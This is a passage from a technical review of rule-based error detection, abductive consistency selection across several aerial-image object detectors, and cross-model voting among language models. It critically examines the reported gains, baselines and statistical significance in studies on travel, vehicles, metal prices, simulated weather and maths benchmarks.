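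The number of errors caught is only a stand-in for the gain in precision. Dividing it by the number of predictions gives an upper bound on that gain, provided the rule flags no more predictions than there are errors. In the first example, the bound is 0.12 and the actual gain is 0.10.

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, object that a learner designed to improve the model's precision isn't designed to find errors. Their version maximises the F1 score of the flags themselves, which is

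2 × errors flagged / (all flags + all errors)

For the cue in the first example, this is 2 × 12 / (20 + 20) = 0.60. The formula has no ε, so the user no longer controls the loss of recall directly.

### Why correcting is harder than detecting

Correcting a label is harder than flagging it as doubtful, because a correction requires a better label. Suppose the 20 flagged pictures, all labelled "truck", show 8 trucks, 5 buses, 4 vans and 3 trams. The flag is useful, since "truck" is right on only 40% of these pictures compared with 80% overall. But "truck" is still the best single guess, and relabelling all 20 as "bus" would reduce the number of right answers from 8 to 5.

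Shakarian and colleagues also prove that relabelling can't raise the new class's precision if the share of relabelled inputs that belong to that class is no higher than the model's existing precision on it. If A had also labelled 100 other pictures "bus" and got 80 of them right, adding the 20 relabelled pictures would lower the precision of "bus" from 80% to 71%.

If a model chooses between only two classes and a rule correctly flags its prediction as wrong, the other class must be right. With more classes, the correction also has to pick the right alternative. Shakarian and colleagues use this difference to explain why relabelling helped more in a two-class task about metal prices than in a five-class task about travel.

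Another way round the limit is to pass flagged cases to a stronger model. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) used Phi-3, a small language model, to turn word problems into equations. The cues for their rules all came from Phi-3 itself, and included the number of equations, the number of operations and the entropy of ten repeated answers. When a rule fired, the system sent the problem to GPT-4o with a description of the suspected fault. Raising ε made the rules flag more answers, which increased the number of calls to GPT-4o.

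On one set of algebra problems, Phi-3 alone got 75.2% right. Sending the 36% of problems that the rules flagged to GPT-4o raised this to 85.7%, while a rival method that sent every problem reached 91.4%. Sending only the flagged problems thus gave about 65% of the gain from sending them all, with 36% of the calls. On a second set, it gave about 70% of the gain with 43% of the calls. Choosing the same number of problems at random would be expected to give only about 36% and 43% of the gain, so the rules were better than chance at finding errors.

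### Tests on travel, vehicles and metal prices

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on GPS tracks, which three neural networks classified as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. The cues were the outputs of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each kind of travel, and a speed limit based on the fastest training examples. For the network called CNN, 98.7% of the predictions the rules flagged were errors, and the rules caught 98.2% of all errors. For the other two networks, the F1 scores for detecting errors were 0.97 and 0.88.

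Relabelling achieved much less. Accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.763 for one network and from 0.747 to 0.760 for another. It stayed at 0.755 for CNN, even though CNN had the best error detection.

These results are hard to reconcile. If the detection figures apply to the same test tracks, replacing each flagged CNN label with one of the other four at random should have raised accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points. The correction learner doesn't replace labels at random, because it discards any rule whose new labels are right no more often than the new class's existing predictions. This protects precision but can exclude changes that would raise accuracy. Still, it is surprising that the yes-or-no classifiers could be used to detect nearly every error but not to identify the right class. The accuracy baseline was the same single network without rules, and Xi and colleagues didn't compare their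 flags with any other error detector.

Kricheli and colleagues compared their method of flagging errors with two baselines. Each image had two labels, a broad one such as "tank" and a specific one such as "T-72". Their cues were the main model's label at the other level, the labels from a second, weaker model trained on the same data, and the outputs of yes-or-no classifiers. One baseline was a single neural network with the same architecture as the main model, trained to predict the main model's errors. The other was Xi's rule learner with the same cues. The table shows each method's F1 score for flagging errors.

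| Images | Neural error predictor | Xi's learner | Kricheli's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% |

The ImageNet result is the most convincing. On OpenImages, the main model got about 42% of specific labels wrong, so flagging every image would already score about 60%.

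Some of the learned rules are facts about the labels, for example that a "tank" can't also be a BM-30, which is a rocket launcher. Contradictions like this can't explain most of the error detection, however. On the military images, the main model's two labels contradicted each other on 7.8% of the test images, but 46% of its specific labels were wrong. The second model and the yes-or-no classifiers probably account for much of the remaining error detection. The contradictions were still useful for retraining the main model. Adding a penalty for breaking the learned rules raised its accuracy on specific labels from 54.4% to 62.4%.

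In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) trained 32 variants of four kinds of neural network to predict whether the next day's price of a metal would be a spike, meaning more than two standard deviations from its recent average. They used one network as the base and took all their cues from the others. A typical learned rule changes the base network's "no spike" to "spike" if a particular other network outputs "spike".

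Together, these rules form an OR rule over the base network and a learned selection of other networks. They can add spikes but not remove them, so recall can't fall. The table shows the network with the best F1 score for each metal, before and after adding the rules.

| Metal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
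| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

Precision hardly changed, which is unusual for an OR rule. However, these rates are based on small counts. The cobalt test period had about 62 spikes, and the rules found about 12 more of them than the base network did. For copper, they found about one more.

Some of the useful cues came from networks very similar to the base. When the base was a convolutional network, the other convolutional networks differed from it only in the number and size of their filters, yet removing them from the cues lowered recall by 6% for magnesium and 19% for cobalt.

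Lee and colleagues compared their rules only with single networks, not with a majority vote or an average of the same 32 networks. Their results therefore don't show whether learning rules worked better than these simpler ways of combining the models. None of the three studies compared its rules with the base model's own confidence, so they don't show that the extra models were needed to find the errors.

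### Whether cues survive a change of data

A rule that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. Suppose the example cue still fires on 20% of A's "truck" predictions, and 60% of those are still wrong, but A's overall precision has dropped from 0.80 to 0.50. The rule now raises precision by only 0.025. If A's precision drops to 0.35, the flagged predictions are right more often than the rest, so withdrawing them lowers precision.

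Shakarian and colleagues call a cue distribution-invariant if it doesn't lower precision on any of a given set of data distributions. They suggest that contradictory labels clearly qualify, such as "Toyota" together with "American" for a car's make and origin. This seems too optimistic, because a contradiction, like a disagreement between models, doesn't show which label is wrong. If the model were much worse at recognising a car's origin on new data, wrong origin labels could cause most of the contradictions, and a rule that withdrew "Toyota" would mostly remove correct labels.

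The three studies differed greatly in how far they tested whether learned cues carry over to new data. Lee and colleagues learned their rules on the first 60% of days and tested them on the rest, and the cues still worked on the later prices. Kricheli and colleagues replaced the labels of some classes with wrong ones and found that error detection got worse only gradually. But they retrained the models and relearned the rules each time, so their test measures how well the method tolerates bad labels, not whether existing cues work on new data.

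Xi and colleagues removed walking and driving from the training data and tested on all five kinds of travel. Rules learned without the missing classes still improved accuracy by 6% to 9%. They attribute this to error detection, but withdrawing a wrong label doesn't supply the right one, so the gain must depend on relabelling among the three known classes or on how they scored withdrawn labels. When they added 20% of the available examples of the missing classes to the data for learning rules, accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

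Aerial images provide a harder test. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) released simulated aerial images in varied weather, along with six object detectors, each trained on one condition, such as fog or snow. Later work, including *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025), applies error-detection rules to several such models at once.

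Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* that hand-written cues don't transfer to new scenes. For example, "the pedestrian isn't on the street" requires a street map, which may not exist for a new place. They replaced these cues with one learned from each detector's embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent what it has detected. For each class, they grouped the embeddings from training into three clusters. A second model then estimated the probability of an error from a new detection's distances to all the cluster centres, and the cue fired when that probability passed a threshold.

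Averaged over the six detectors and 15 test sets with mixed weather, 74% of this error detector's flags marked real errors, but it caught only 19% of the errors. In unfamiliar weather, the absence of a flag is therefore little evidence that a detection is correct. On one test set, the hand-written and learned cues together flagged 8,673 detections but agreed on only 405 (4.7%). Using both should therefore catch more errors, but it also withdrew more correct predictions. The final F1 score did not improve, whether a detection was flagged when either cue fired or only when both did.

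## Choosing a consistent set of predictions from several models

Withdrawing a suspect prediction can never raise recall, but another model may have labelled the same object correctly. The method in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* therefore runs several object detectors on the same images. Each detector's own error-detection rules remove some of its predictions. A search then accepts as many of the remaining predictions as it can while keeping contradictions, such as one object labelled both "truck" and "bus", under a set limit.

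Abduction means reasoning from observations to assumptions that would explain them. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, illustrate it with wet shoes. Rain or a sprinkler makes grass wet, wet grass makes shoes wet, and it never rains while the sprinkler is on. Either rain or the sprinkler could explain wet shoes, but if it didn't rain, only the sprinkler could. An explanation has to account for the observation without contradicting the known rules. For a group of detectors, the observations are their predictions, and the assumptions are about which predictions to trust.

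### Repairing one model's output with logic

Earlier methods used logic to repair the output of a single network. In Dai and colleagues' abductive learning framework, a network reads the symbols in pictures of binary equations such as 1+10=11, and a logic program checks whether the readings are consistent. The network starts with random weights, so its first readings contradict one another. The logic program can detect a contradiction but can't locate the misread symbols. The method therefore searches over their possible positions, and the program fills in symbols that restore consistency. These corrections then serve as labels for training the network.

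*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) also applies rules to a network that has finished training, treating the network's outputs as probabilities of facts. Suppose a network reading a Sudoku board gives a cell a 0.55 probability of containing 1 and 0.45 of containing 2. If the row already has a 1, the rules leave only 2. A network trained on 15 boards read 15% of test boards without a mistake. Forbidding repeated digits raised this to 49%, and also requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the network read every test board correctly without the rules.

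In *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained a network to flag its own mistakes. The network outputs a digit and a flag for each cell of a Sudoku, and training favours flagging digits whose removal makes the rest of the board fit the rules better. A solver then refills the flagged cells. This method solved 93.5% of boards with handwritten digits, compared with 64.3% when the solver instead refilled the 20% of cells with the lowest confidence. The flags caught 99% of the network's errors, compared with 83% for low confidence.

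Sudoku suits these methods unusually well because its rules link every cell to 20 others, so a wrong digit is likely to conflict with another digit. Objects in an aerial photograph have few such links. If a detector gives each object one label, it never breaks a rule that no object can have two labels, however many of its labels are wrong. Adding a second detector makes that rule useful, because the two can give the same object different labels.

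A consistent set of predictions can still be wrong. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) proves that a wrong explanation can persist through training as long as it satisfies the constraints. Suppose a model has to learn two classes, 0 and 1, from the sum of the labels in each pair of inputs. A sum of 1 fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so if the model favours the wrong order, training on that pair strengthens its mistake. The paper also shows that training can get stuck on wrong labels even when only the true labels satisfy all the constraints together.

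### Accepting or rejecting model-class pairs

For detectors A and B and an object x, the logic program contains rules of this form:

error(A, truck, x) ← A(x) = truck and cue(x)

assign(truck, x) ← A(x) = truck and accept(A, truck) and not error(A, truck, x)

not assign(bus, x) ← assign(truck, x)

The error rule comes from the detector's own training data, so it doesn't require knowing in advance how the detectors behave together. The statement accept(A, truck) means that A's "truck" predictions are assumed to be trustworthy. Under that assumption, the assign rule gives x the label "truck" if A predicts it and no error rule fires, even if no other detector predicts "truck". The last rule forbids two labels for one object.

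Each assumption covers all of a detector's predictions of one class. Six detectors and four classes make 24 model-class pairs, and there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to choose which pairs to accept. The method looks for the choice that solves

maximise Pred(H) subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ

where H is the set of accepted pairs, Pred(H) is the number of labels they assign, Inc(H) is the share of objects with contradictory labels, and δ is the budget for contradictions. As before, ε limits the recall that the error rules may sacrifice.

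In their 2026 follow-up to the original study, Leiva and colleagues justify maximising the number of labels partly by arguing that well-trained detectors make mostly correct predictions, so keeping more of those predictions raises recall. That argument is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, which are the conditions the method is meant for.

### A case with three objects

Suppose A and B examine a scene with three objects:

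| Object | A's label | B's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck | truck |
| 2 | truck (confidence 0.9) | bus (confidence 0.6) |
| 3 | not detected | bus |

Three model-class pairs have predictions: A's "truck", B's "truck" and B's "bus". Accepting all three assigns four labels, two of them to object 2, so one of the three objects has contradictory labels.

If δ = 0, the method must reject at least one pair. Rejecting B's "bus" leaves object 3 without a label, so only two labels remain. Rejecting A's "truck" leaves three labels, because B also labelled object 1 "truck". The method therefore rejects A's "truck" and labels object 2 "bus", even though A was more confident.

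If δ = 0.4, the contradiction is within the allowed limit and the method accepts all three pairs. A tie-breaker then keeps the label with the higher confidence, so object 2 is labeled a truck. An error rule could produce the same result at any δ. If its cue is present for B's "bus" on object 2, the rule removes only that prediction and keeps B's "bus" on object 3.

None of these outcomes depends on what object 2 really is. At δ = 0, A's label is rejected because B's predictions cover more of the other objects, and that coverage is hardly evidence about object 2.

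### Exact search, greedy search and the tie-breaker

The exact version of the method is an integer program, which searches for the best whole-number values of a set of variables under linear constraints. Here each variable is 0 or 1:

| Variable | Meaning when it equals 1 |
|---|---|
| A(c, ω) | Object ω gets class c |
| X(ω, f, c) | The solution uses detector f's prediction of class c for object ω |
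| Elim(f, c) | The solution rejects all of detector f's predictions of class c |
| Con(ω, c, c′) | Object ω has two incompatible classes, c and c′ |

The program maximises the total number of assigned labels. Its constraints, in plain words, are:

- A solution can't use a prediction from a rejected pair.
- Using a prediction gives the object that label, and an object can have a label only if some used prediction supports it.
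- Two incompatible labels on one object count as a conflict.
- Every object gets at least one label.
- The number of conflicts stays within the budget.

As printed, these constraints forbid using predictions from a rejected pair but don't require using every prediction from an accepted one. In the example with δ = 0, the program could accept all three pairs and leave out B's "bus" on object 2. That also assigns three labels without a conflict, so it ties with rejecting A's "truck", even though the two solutions give object 2 different labels.

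The budget is a second difficulty because the original paper's formula limits the number of conflicts to δ itself, which allows none when δ is below 1. Leiva and colleagues limit the number to δ times the number of assigned labels, which is closer to the stated idea of a rate.

The greedy version considers one model-class pair at a time. For each pair it tries several values of ε and keeps the one that adds the most predictions without exceeding the budget. If no value works, it skips the pair. With 11 values of ε, six detectors and four classes, this takes 264 checks. The greedy search never revisits a decision, so its result depends on the order of the pairs. In the example with δ = 0, starting with A's "truck" would exclude B's "bus" and leave object 3 unlabelled, unless a stricter error rule withdrew B's prediction on object 2.

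The greedy search is much faster than the integer program. In the follow-up's tests, it took 2 to 20 seconds per test set of about 1,300 to 6,700 objects, while the integer program took 4 to 6 minutes.

### The experiment in simulated weather

The original experiment extended Ngu and colleagues' collection of simulated aerial images. It used six detectors, each trained on images from one condition (rain, snow, fog, falling maple leaves, dust or clear weather), to find pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. The 15 test sets mixed several kinds of weather at different intensities, so none matched any detector's training data.

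The baselines were the best single detector, the average of the six detectors, and a majority vote. The table gives the mean F1 over all 15 test sets and the F1 on the hardest set.

| Method | Mean F1 | F1 on the hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program with tie-breaker | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Greedy search with tie-breaker | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Best single detector | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Average single detector | 0.35 | 0.12 |
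| Majority vote | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The integer program had the highest F1 on every test set, though it tied with the greedy search on one. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* reports average relative gains for the program of about 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy over the best single detector. The absolute gain in F1 averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.12.

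The scores remain low, and the output on the hardest set isn't usable despite a relative gain of 17% in F1. Accuracy on that set, calculated as correct detections divided by the total of correct, wrong and missed ones, was 0.11. That is about eight wrong or missed detections for every correct one.

The greedy search was less convincing, beating the best single detector on eight test sets, tying on three and losing on four. Without the tie-breaker, its F1 fell by between 10% and 17%, which put it below the best single detector on 14 of the 15 sets. Its advantage therefore depended on comparing the detectors' confidence as well as searching for consistency.

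Removing the tie-breaker from the integer program did not change the results on any test set. This is surprising because a second label on an object counts as an extra label, so the program should use its whole conflict budget and leave ties to break. The printed formula sets a budget that allows no conflicts, which would explain the result. But under that budget the choice of δ below 1 shouldn't matter either, and the study found that it did, so the code may have differed from the formula.

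### How the experiment used the test labels

The experimenters tried 11 values of δ on the test sets and reported results for the best ones, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. This favours the method, because someone using it in a new environment has no labels for choosing δ. The strongest baseline has a similar advantage, since identifying the best of six detectors also takes labels. Still, on ten of the 15 sets the gain in F1 was 0.05 or less, small enough that the choice of δ could explain some of it. A fairer test would choose δ on some weather mixtures and measure F1 on others.

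The method also assumes that every detector uses the same name for the same object. Detectors output boxes without names, so boxes that belong to the same object have to be matched first. The experimenters matched them using the ground truth, the simulator's record of the real objects. They assigned a detection to a real object if the area shared by their two boxes was more than 90% of the total area the boxes covered together, and used a fallback procedure for the rest.

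A deployed system has no record of the real objects, so it would have to match the detectors' boxes to one another. Matching boxes from two neighbouring vehicles could create a false contradiction, and failing to match boxes from the same vehicle could hide a real contradiction.

Leiva and colleagues relied on the ground truth even more heavily in their follow-up. Before combining the detectors on the simulated images, they removed every detection that matched no real object, so the only wrong detections left were mislabeled real objects. That makes the scores hard to compare with those of a working detector, which sometimes draws boxes where there is no object. They list finding such boxes without ground truth as future work.

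### Why the majority vote did so badly

The majority vote had a mean F1 of 0.20, lower than the individual detectors' average of 0.35, and this gap needs explaining. The original study describes the vote only as choosing the most common class across the detectors, so it is unclear how the vote treated detectors that missed the object.

This choice matters a great deal in object detection. Suppose six detectors always label pedestrians correctly when they find them, but each finds a given pedestrian with probability only 0.5, independently of the others. At least one detector finds the pedestrian 98% of the time, but a vote that needs four detectors would miss the pedestrian about two-thirds of the time.

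The follow-up supports this explanation. Leiva and colleagues trained six new detectors based on vision transformers, a different network architecture, and tested several voting rules on the same 15 test sets:

| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote among detectors that found the object | 0.636 |
| Integer program with tie-breaker | 0.632 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 |
| Vote that requires at least four detectors to find the object | 0.46 |
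| Vote that counts each missed detection as a vote for "no object" | 0.46 |

The plurality vote did as well as abduction, and the two stricter votes did worse than the best single detector. The original vote was probably one of the stricter votes. If so, it did poorly because of how it handled missed detections, not because of a general weakness of voting. Plurality voting and abduction both pool the objects that different detectors found, which seems to provide most of their gain over a single detector.

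Some of the original vote's scores also look like errors. For an accuracy of a, F1 should equal 2a/(1 + a), and the other methods' scores fit this formula closely. On one test set, the majority vote has an accuracy of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.28, but the formula gives an F1 of 0.51. Recalculating all 15 F1 scores from the accuracies raises the vote's mean F1 from 0.20 to about 0.30. That is still well below the best single detector, but the gap is about half as large as before.

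### What the experiments leave out

Neither study compared abduction with averaging the detectors' scores, or with box fusion, which merges overlapping boxes from several detectors and usually gives more weight to confident ones. Methods that use confidence throughout would be worth comparing because the greedy search depended so much on it. But they might fail here, because a detector trained in clear weather can be confidently wrong in fog.

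The contribution of the error-detection rules is also uncertain. The follow-up's hand-written and learned rules flagged almost entirely different detections, yet swapping one set for the other changed the final F1 by less than 0.002 on the test sets compared. The two sets may be equally useful in different ways. A simpler explanation is that the rules hardly affect the result, because other detectors usually supply a label when the rules withdraw one. Running the same search without error rules would help to decide between these explanations.

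Better selection can improve the scores only to a limited extent, because no method that chooses among existing predictions can recover an object that every detector missed or mislabelled. Leiva and colleagues calculated the highest score that selection could reach on each test set and found that both the plurality vote and abduction came close to it. On the hardest set, both had an F1 of 0.34, so most objects there probably had no correct label from any detector.

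They also tested the method on real aerial photographs of vehicles, with one detector for colour images and one for infrared. Abduction and the plurality vote tied again, at an F1 of 0.672, just below the infrared detector alone at 0.680. The two detectors almost never gave the same object different labels, so abduction had almost no contradictions to resolve. Yet about a fifth of the detections it accepted were wrong, and it missed about 42% of the vehicles, so the rarity of contradictions was a very poor guide to the number of errors.

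### When several detectors are corrupted together

Abduction did better than voting when Leiva and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. Their simulated attacker targeted each object with probability p, chose three of the six detectors, and changed their labels for that object to the same wrong class. That class wins a plurality vote unless the other three detectors all find the object and agree on a different label, which produces only a tie.

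| Share of objects attacked | Best single detector | Plurality vote | Greedy search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

At 20%, abduction and voting were still tied. The integer program's lead then grew to 0.07 at 90%. On the real photographs, where the attacker corrupted one of the two detectors, the lead at 90% was smaller: the integer program scored 0.395 and the plurality vote 0.376.

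Leiva and colleagues attribute the result to judging predictions by their consistency instead of counting votes, but the error rules may be at least as important. The attack changes a detector's label but apparently not the embedding behind it, so a vehicle relabelled "pedestrian" still has a vehicle's embedding. The learned cue relies on this kind of mismatch. It would be less reliable against an attacker who altered the image itself, because that could change the embedding as well.

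The rules can't explain the whole advantage over voting, since the greedy search used them too and gained only 0.02 over voting at 90%. A plurality vote among only the predictions left after applying the error rules would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from abduction.

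## Agreement rules for language models

The aerial-image detectors chose among four classes, so a program could compare their labels directly. Language models write free text, so a program has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "1/2" and "one half", before it can count votes.

### Grouping answers before the vote

Answers that count as the same form an equivalence class, and the largest class wins the vote. The test for sameness depends on the task. For mathematics, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used software that checks whether two expressions are equal. For programming, it ran the models' programs on about 25 test inputs per task and grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converted each answer into an embedding of its meaning and grouped answers whose embeddings were close enough.

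All of these tests make mistakes. They split the votes for a correct answer written in different ways if they are too strict, and merge answers that differ if they are too loose. For example, the embeddings of "3 metres" and "−3 metres" may be very close because the texts are nearly identical, and two programs can agree on 25 inputs but differ on the next.

Free-form answers have an advantage over fixed options because there are many ways to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win a plurality vote even when most models are wrong, provided the wrong answers scatter. The advantage disappears if the wrong models all give the same answer.

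### Four models against one model's repeated answers

Liu measured how much agreement between separately trained models helps in choosing an answer. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, from four different developers. Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and three methods each chose one of them:

- Self-consistency chose the most common final answer among the 12.
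- Self-scoring had Qwen rate each candidate from 0 to 10 and chose the highest-rated one.
- Cross-model consensus had the other three models solve the problem once each, without seeing the candidates, and chose the candidate that matched the most of their answers. Ties went to the answer that was more common among the 12.

All three methods chose from the same candidates, so differences in the candidates can't explain differences in accuracy. The last column of the table gives the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which is the highest accuracy any method of choosing could achieve.

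| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Cross-model consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
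| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The largest lead over self-consistency, 20 points on AIME 2024, is also among the least certain results because each AIME set has only 30 problems. That lead amounts to six problems, and the 2025 lead to two. The 7-point lead on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it comes from 674 problems. On GPQA the lead was five questions, which is not statistically significant. When DeepSeek generated the candidates instead of Qwen, the GPQA lead grew to 6.6 points and was significant, but the AIME 2025 lead disappeared.

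Liu also compared the panel with four trained verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, the best of them, AceMath-72B, chose a correct solution 95.6% of the time. The panel scored 96.6%, a difference of five problems, which isn't significant. The other three verifiers scored between 92.8% and 94.6%, significantly below the panel. On GPQA, the four verifiers scored between 26.8% and 32.3%, all below plain self-consistency. Much of the panel's lead over them on science is therefore due to verifiers built for maths working badly on other subjects.

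The low scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are suspicious. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 85% right on a sample of 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Liu's whole panel, which included that model, got 45.8% when it answered the questions directly. Liu's study describes GPQA as graded by option letter, yet the GPQA mistakes it discusses are free-text answers. A faulty answer-matching step may have counted many correct answers as wrong. The same grader scored every method, so the comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the scores.

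### Diversity or stronger panel members

The panel may outperform self-consistency because Claude and Kimi are better than Qwen at competition maths. If they are, choosing the Qwen candidate that matches their answers will raise accuracy, however similar the models' errors are.

To test this, Liu compared two kinds of panel with the same average member accuracy. Single-model panels took several answers from one model, with results averaged over the four models, and mixed panels took one answer each from different models. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels were more accurate by 13.3 points with two answers, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was close to zero, between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

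Liu concludes that the gain comes from diversity, but matching panels on average accuracy doesn't remove the effect of strong members. Suppose two models solve every problem and the other two solve none. Panels that each resample a single model are right 50% of the time on average across the four models. A mixed panel of all four is always right if the two weak models give different wrong answers, because the two correct answers match. The mixed panel gains 50 points over that average, but either strong model alone would do just as well.

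Something like this seems to have happened on AIME 2024. Removing Claude or Kimi from the four-model panel lowered its accuracy from 70% to 50%, whereas removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. The gain also disappeared on the two benchmarks where Liu describes the members as about equally strong. Liu attributes this to there being little diversity left to exploit, but on GPQA the errors of different models were still less correlated (0.46) than those of one model's repeated answers (0.60).

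The experiments show that a mixed panel can beat its average member by a wide margin, but they don't show that it beats its best member. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On 164 programming tasks, for example, the panel's consensus program passed the tests 90.9% of the time, while the members' pass rates ranged from 81.1% to 93.3%.

A mixed panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task. One answer from each of the four models gave 70% accuracy on AIME 2024, while 32 answers from Qwen gave only 43.3%. One version of the panel needed fewer answers because two models answered first and the other two ran only if the first two disagreed. It matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of 4. On GPQA, the first two models disagreed on 70% of questions,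 so the average was 3.4.

### How often a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer

Under a unanimity rule, Liu's four models answered 85% of MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro they agreed on 48% of questions and were right on only 70% of those. The difference depends on how often all the models give the same wrong answer. Liu derives a formula for this from three measured quantities: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the shared-misconception rate s, which is the probability that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it errs.

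The derivation has three steps:

1. Let p be the probability that a model solves a given problem. Problems differ in difficulty, so p varies between them. The formula assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean a. A second parameter, k, controls its spread. Setting k = 1/ρ − 1 makes the correlation between two models' errors equal to ρ.
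2. On a problem with a given p, the models err independently, so all M of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. The average of this over all problems is a product of M fractions, ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1.
3. Each wrong model gives the popular wrong answer with probability s, so all M give it with probability sᴹ.

Multiplying the last two results gives

P(all M agree on one wrong answer) = sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1

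Suppose three models are each right on 70% of problems, their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and half of all wrong answers are the popular one. Then k = 1/0.25 − 1 = 3 and (1 − a)k = 0.9. The chance that one model errs is 0.9/3 = 0.30. The chance that a second errs given that the first did is 1.9/4 = 0.475, and the chance that the third errs given that both others did is 2.9/5 = 0.58. Multiplying these gives an 8.3% chance that all three err, and multiplying by 0.5³ gives a 1.0% chance that they all give the popular wrong answer. With independent errors, that chance would be 0.3³ × 0.5³, or 0.34%, so the correlation triples it.

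Under the same model, all three are right on 44.5% of problems, so about 2.3% of unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 1.0% if the errors were independent.

The formula's weakest assumption is that s is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that on half of the problems every wrong model gives the popular wrong answer, and on the other half none does. The average s is still 0.5, but the chance of a unanimous wrong answer rises from 1.0% to 4.1%. The average therefore greatly understates the effect of problems that lead wrong models to the same answer.

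On multiple-choice questions, several wrong options can be popular at once. The original formula, which allows for only one, predicted that the panel would agree on a wrong answer on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the true rate was 14.3%. Liu replaced sᴹ with a sum of similar terms, one for each common wrong answer, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%. Across all seven benchmarks, the revised formula was off by an average of 0.9 percentage points, though the true rate was 4% or less on six of them, which makes a small average error less impressive. On OlympiadBench, it predicted 2.2% and the true rate was 4.0%. Estimating the formula's inputs also requires correct answers for a few hundred problems, although the vote requires none.

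Liu says that these shared errors are close to zero in maths and more common in science. The data don't clearly support this, because the rate is higher on OlympiadBench, a maths benchmark (4.0%), than on GPQA, a science benchmark (3.0%). The GPQA figure also represents only six questions. On two of them, the models were right and the grader failed to match their answers to the key. On a third, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key had the same quantity per gram.

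### A majority that lost to its best member

When panel members differ greatly in strength, a majority vote can do worse than the best members alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions on Colombian law to 15 language models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest got 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, about 10 points better than the average member, but four models did better alone.

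Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The models' unequal strength must also have mattered, since a vote of 15 models usually gives the wrong answer when only the best four are right.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore overstate what the 98.4% shows when they take it to mean that the group collectively has the answers and the vote fails to pick them out. They also claim that no unsupervised rule can recover the answers the vote misses, but they tested only an unweighted majority vote.

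### The limit set by simultaneous failure

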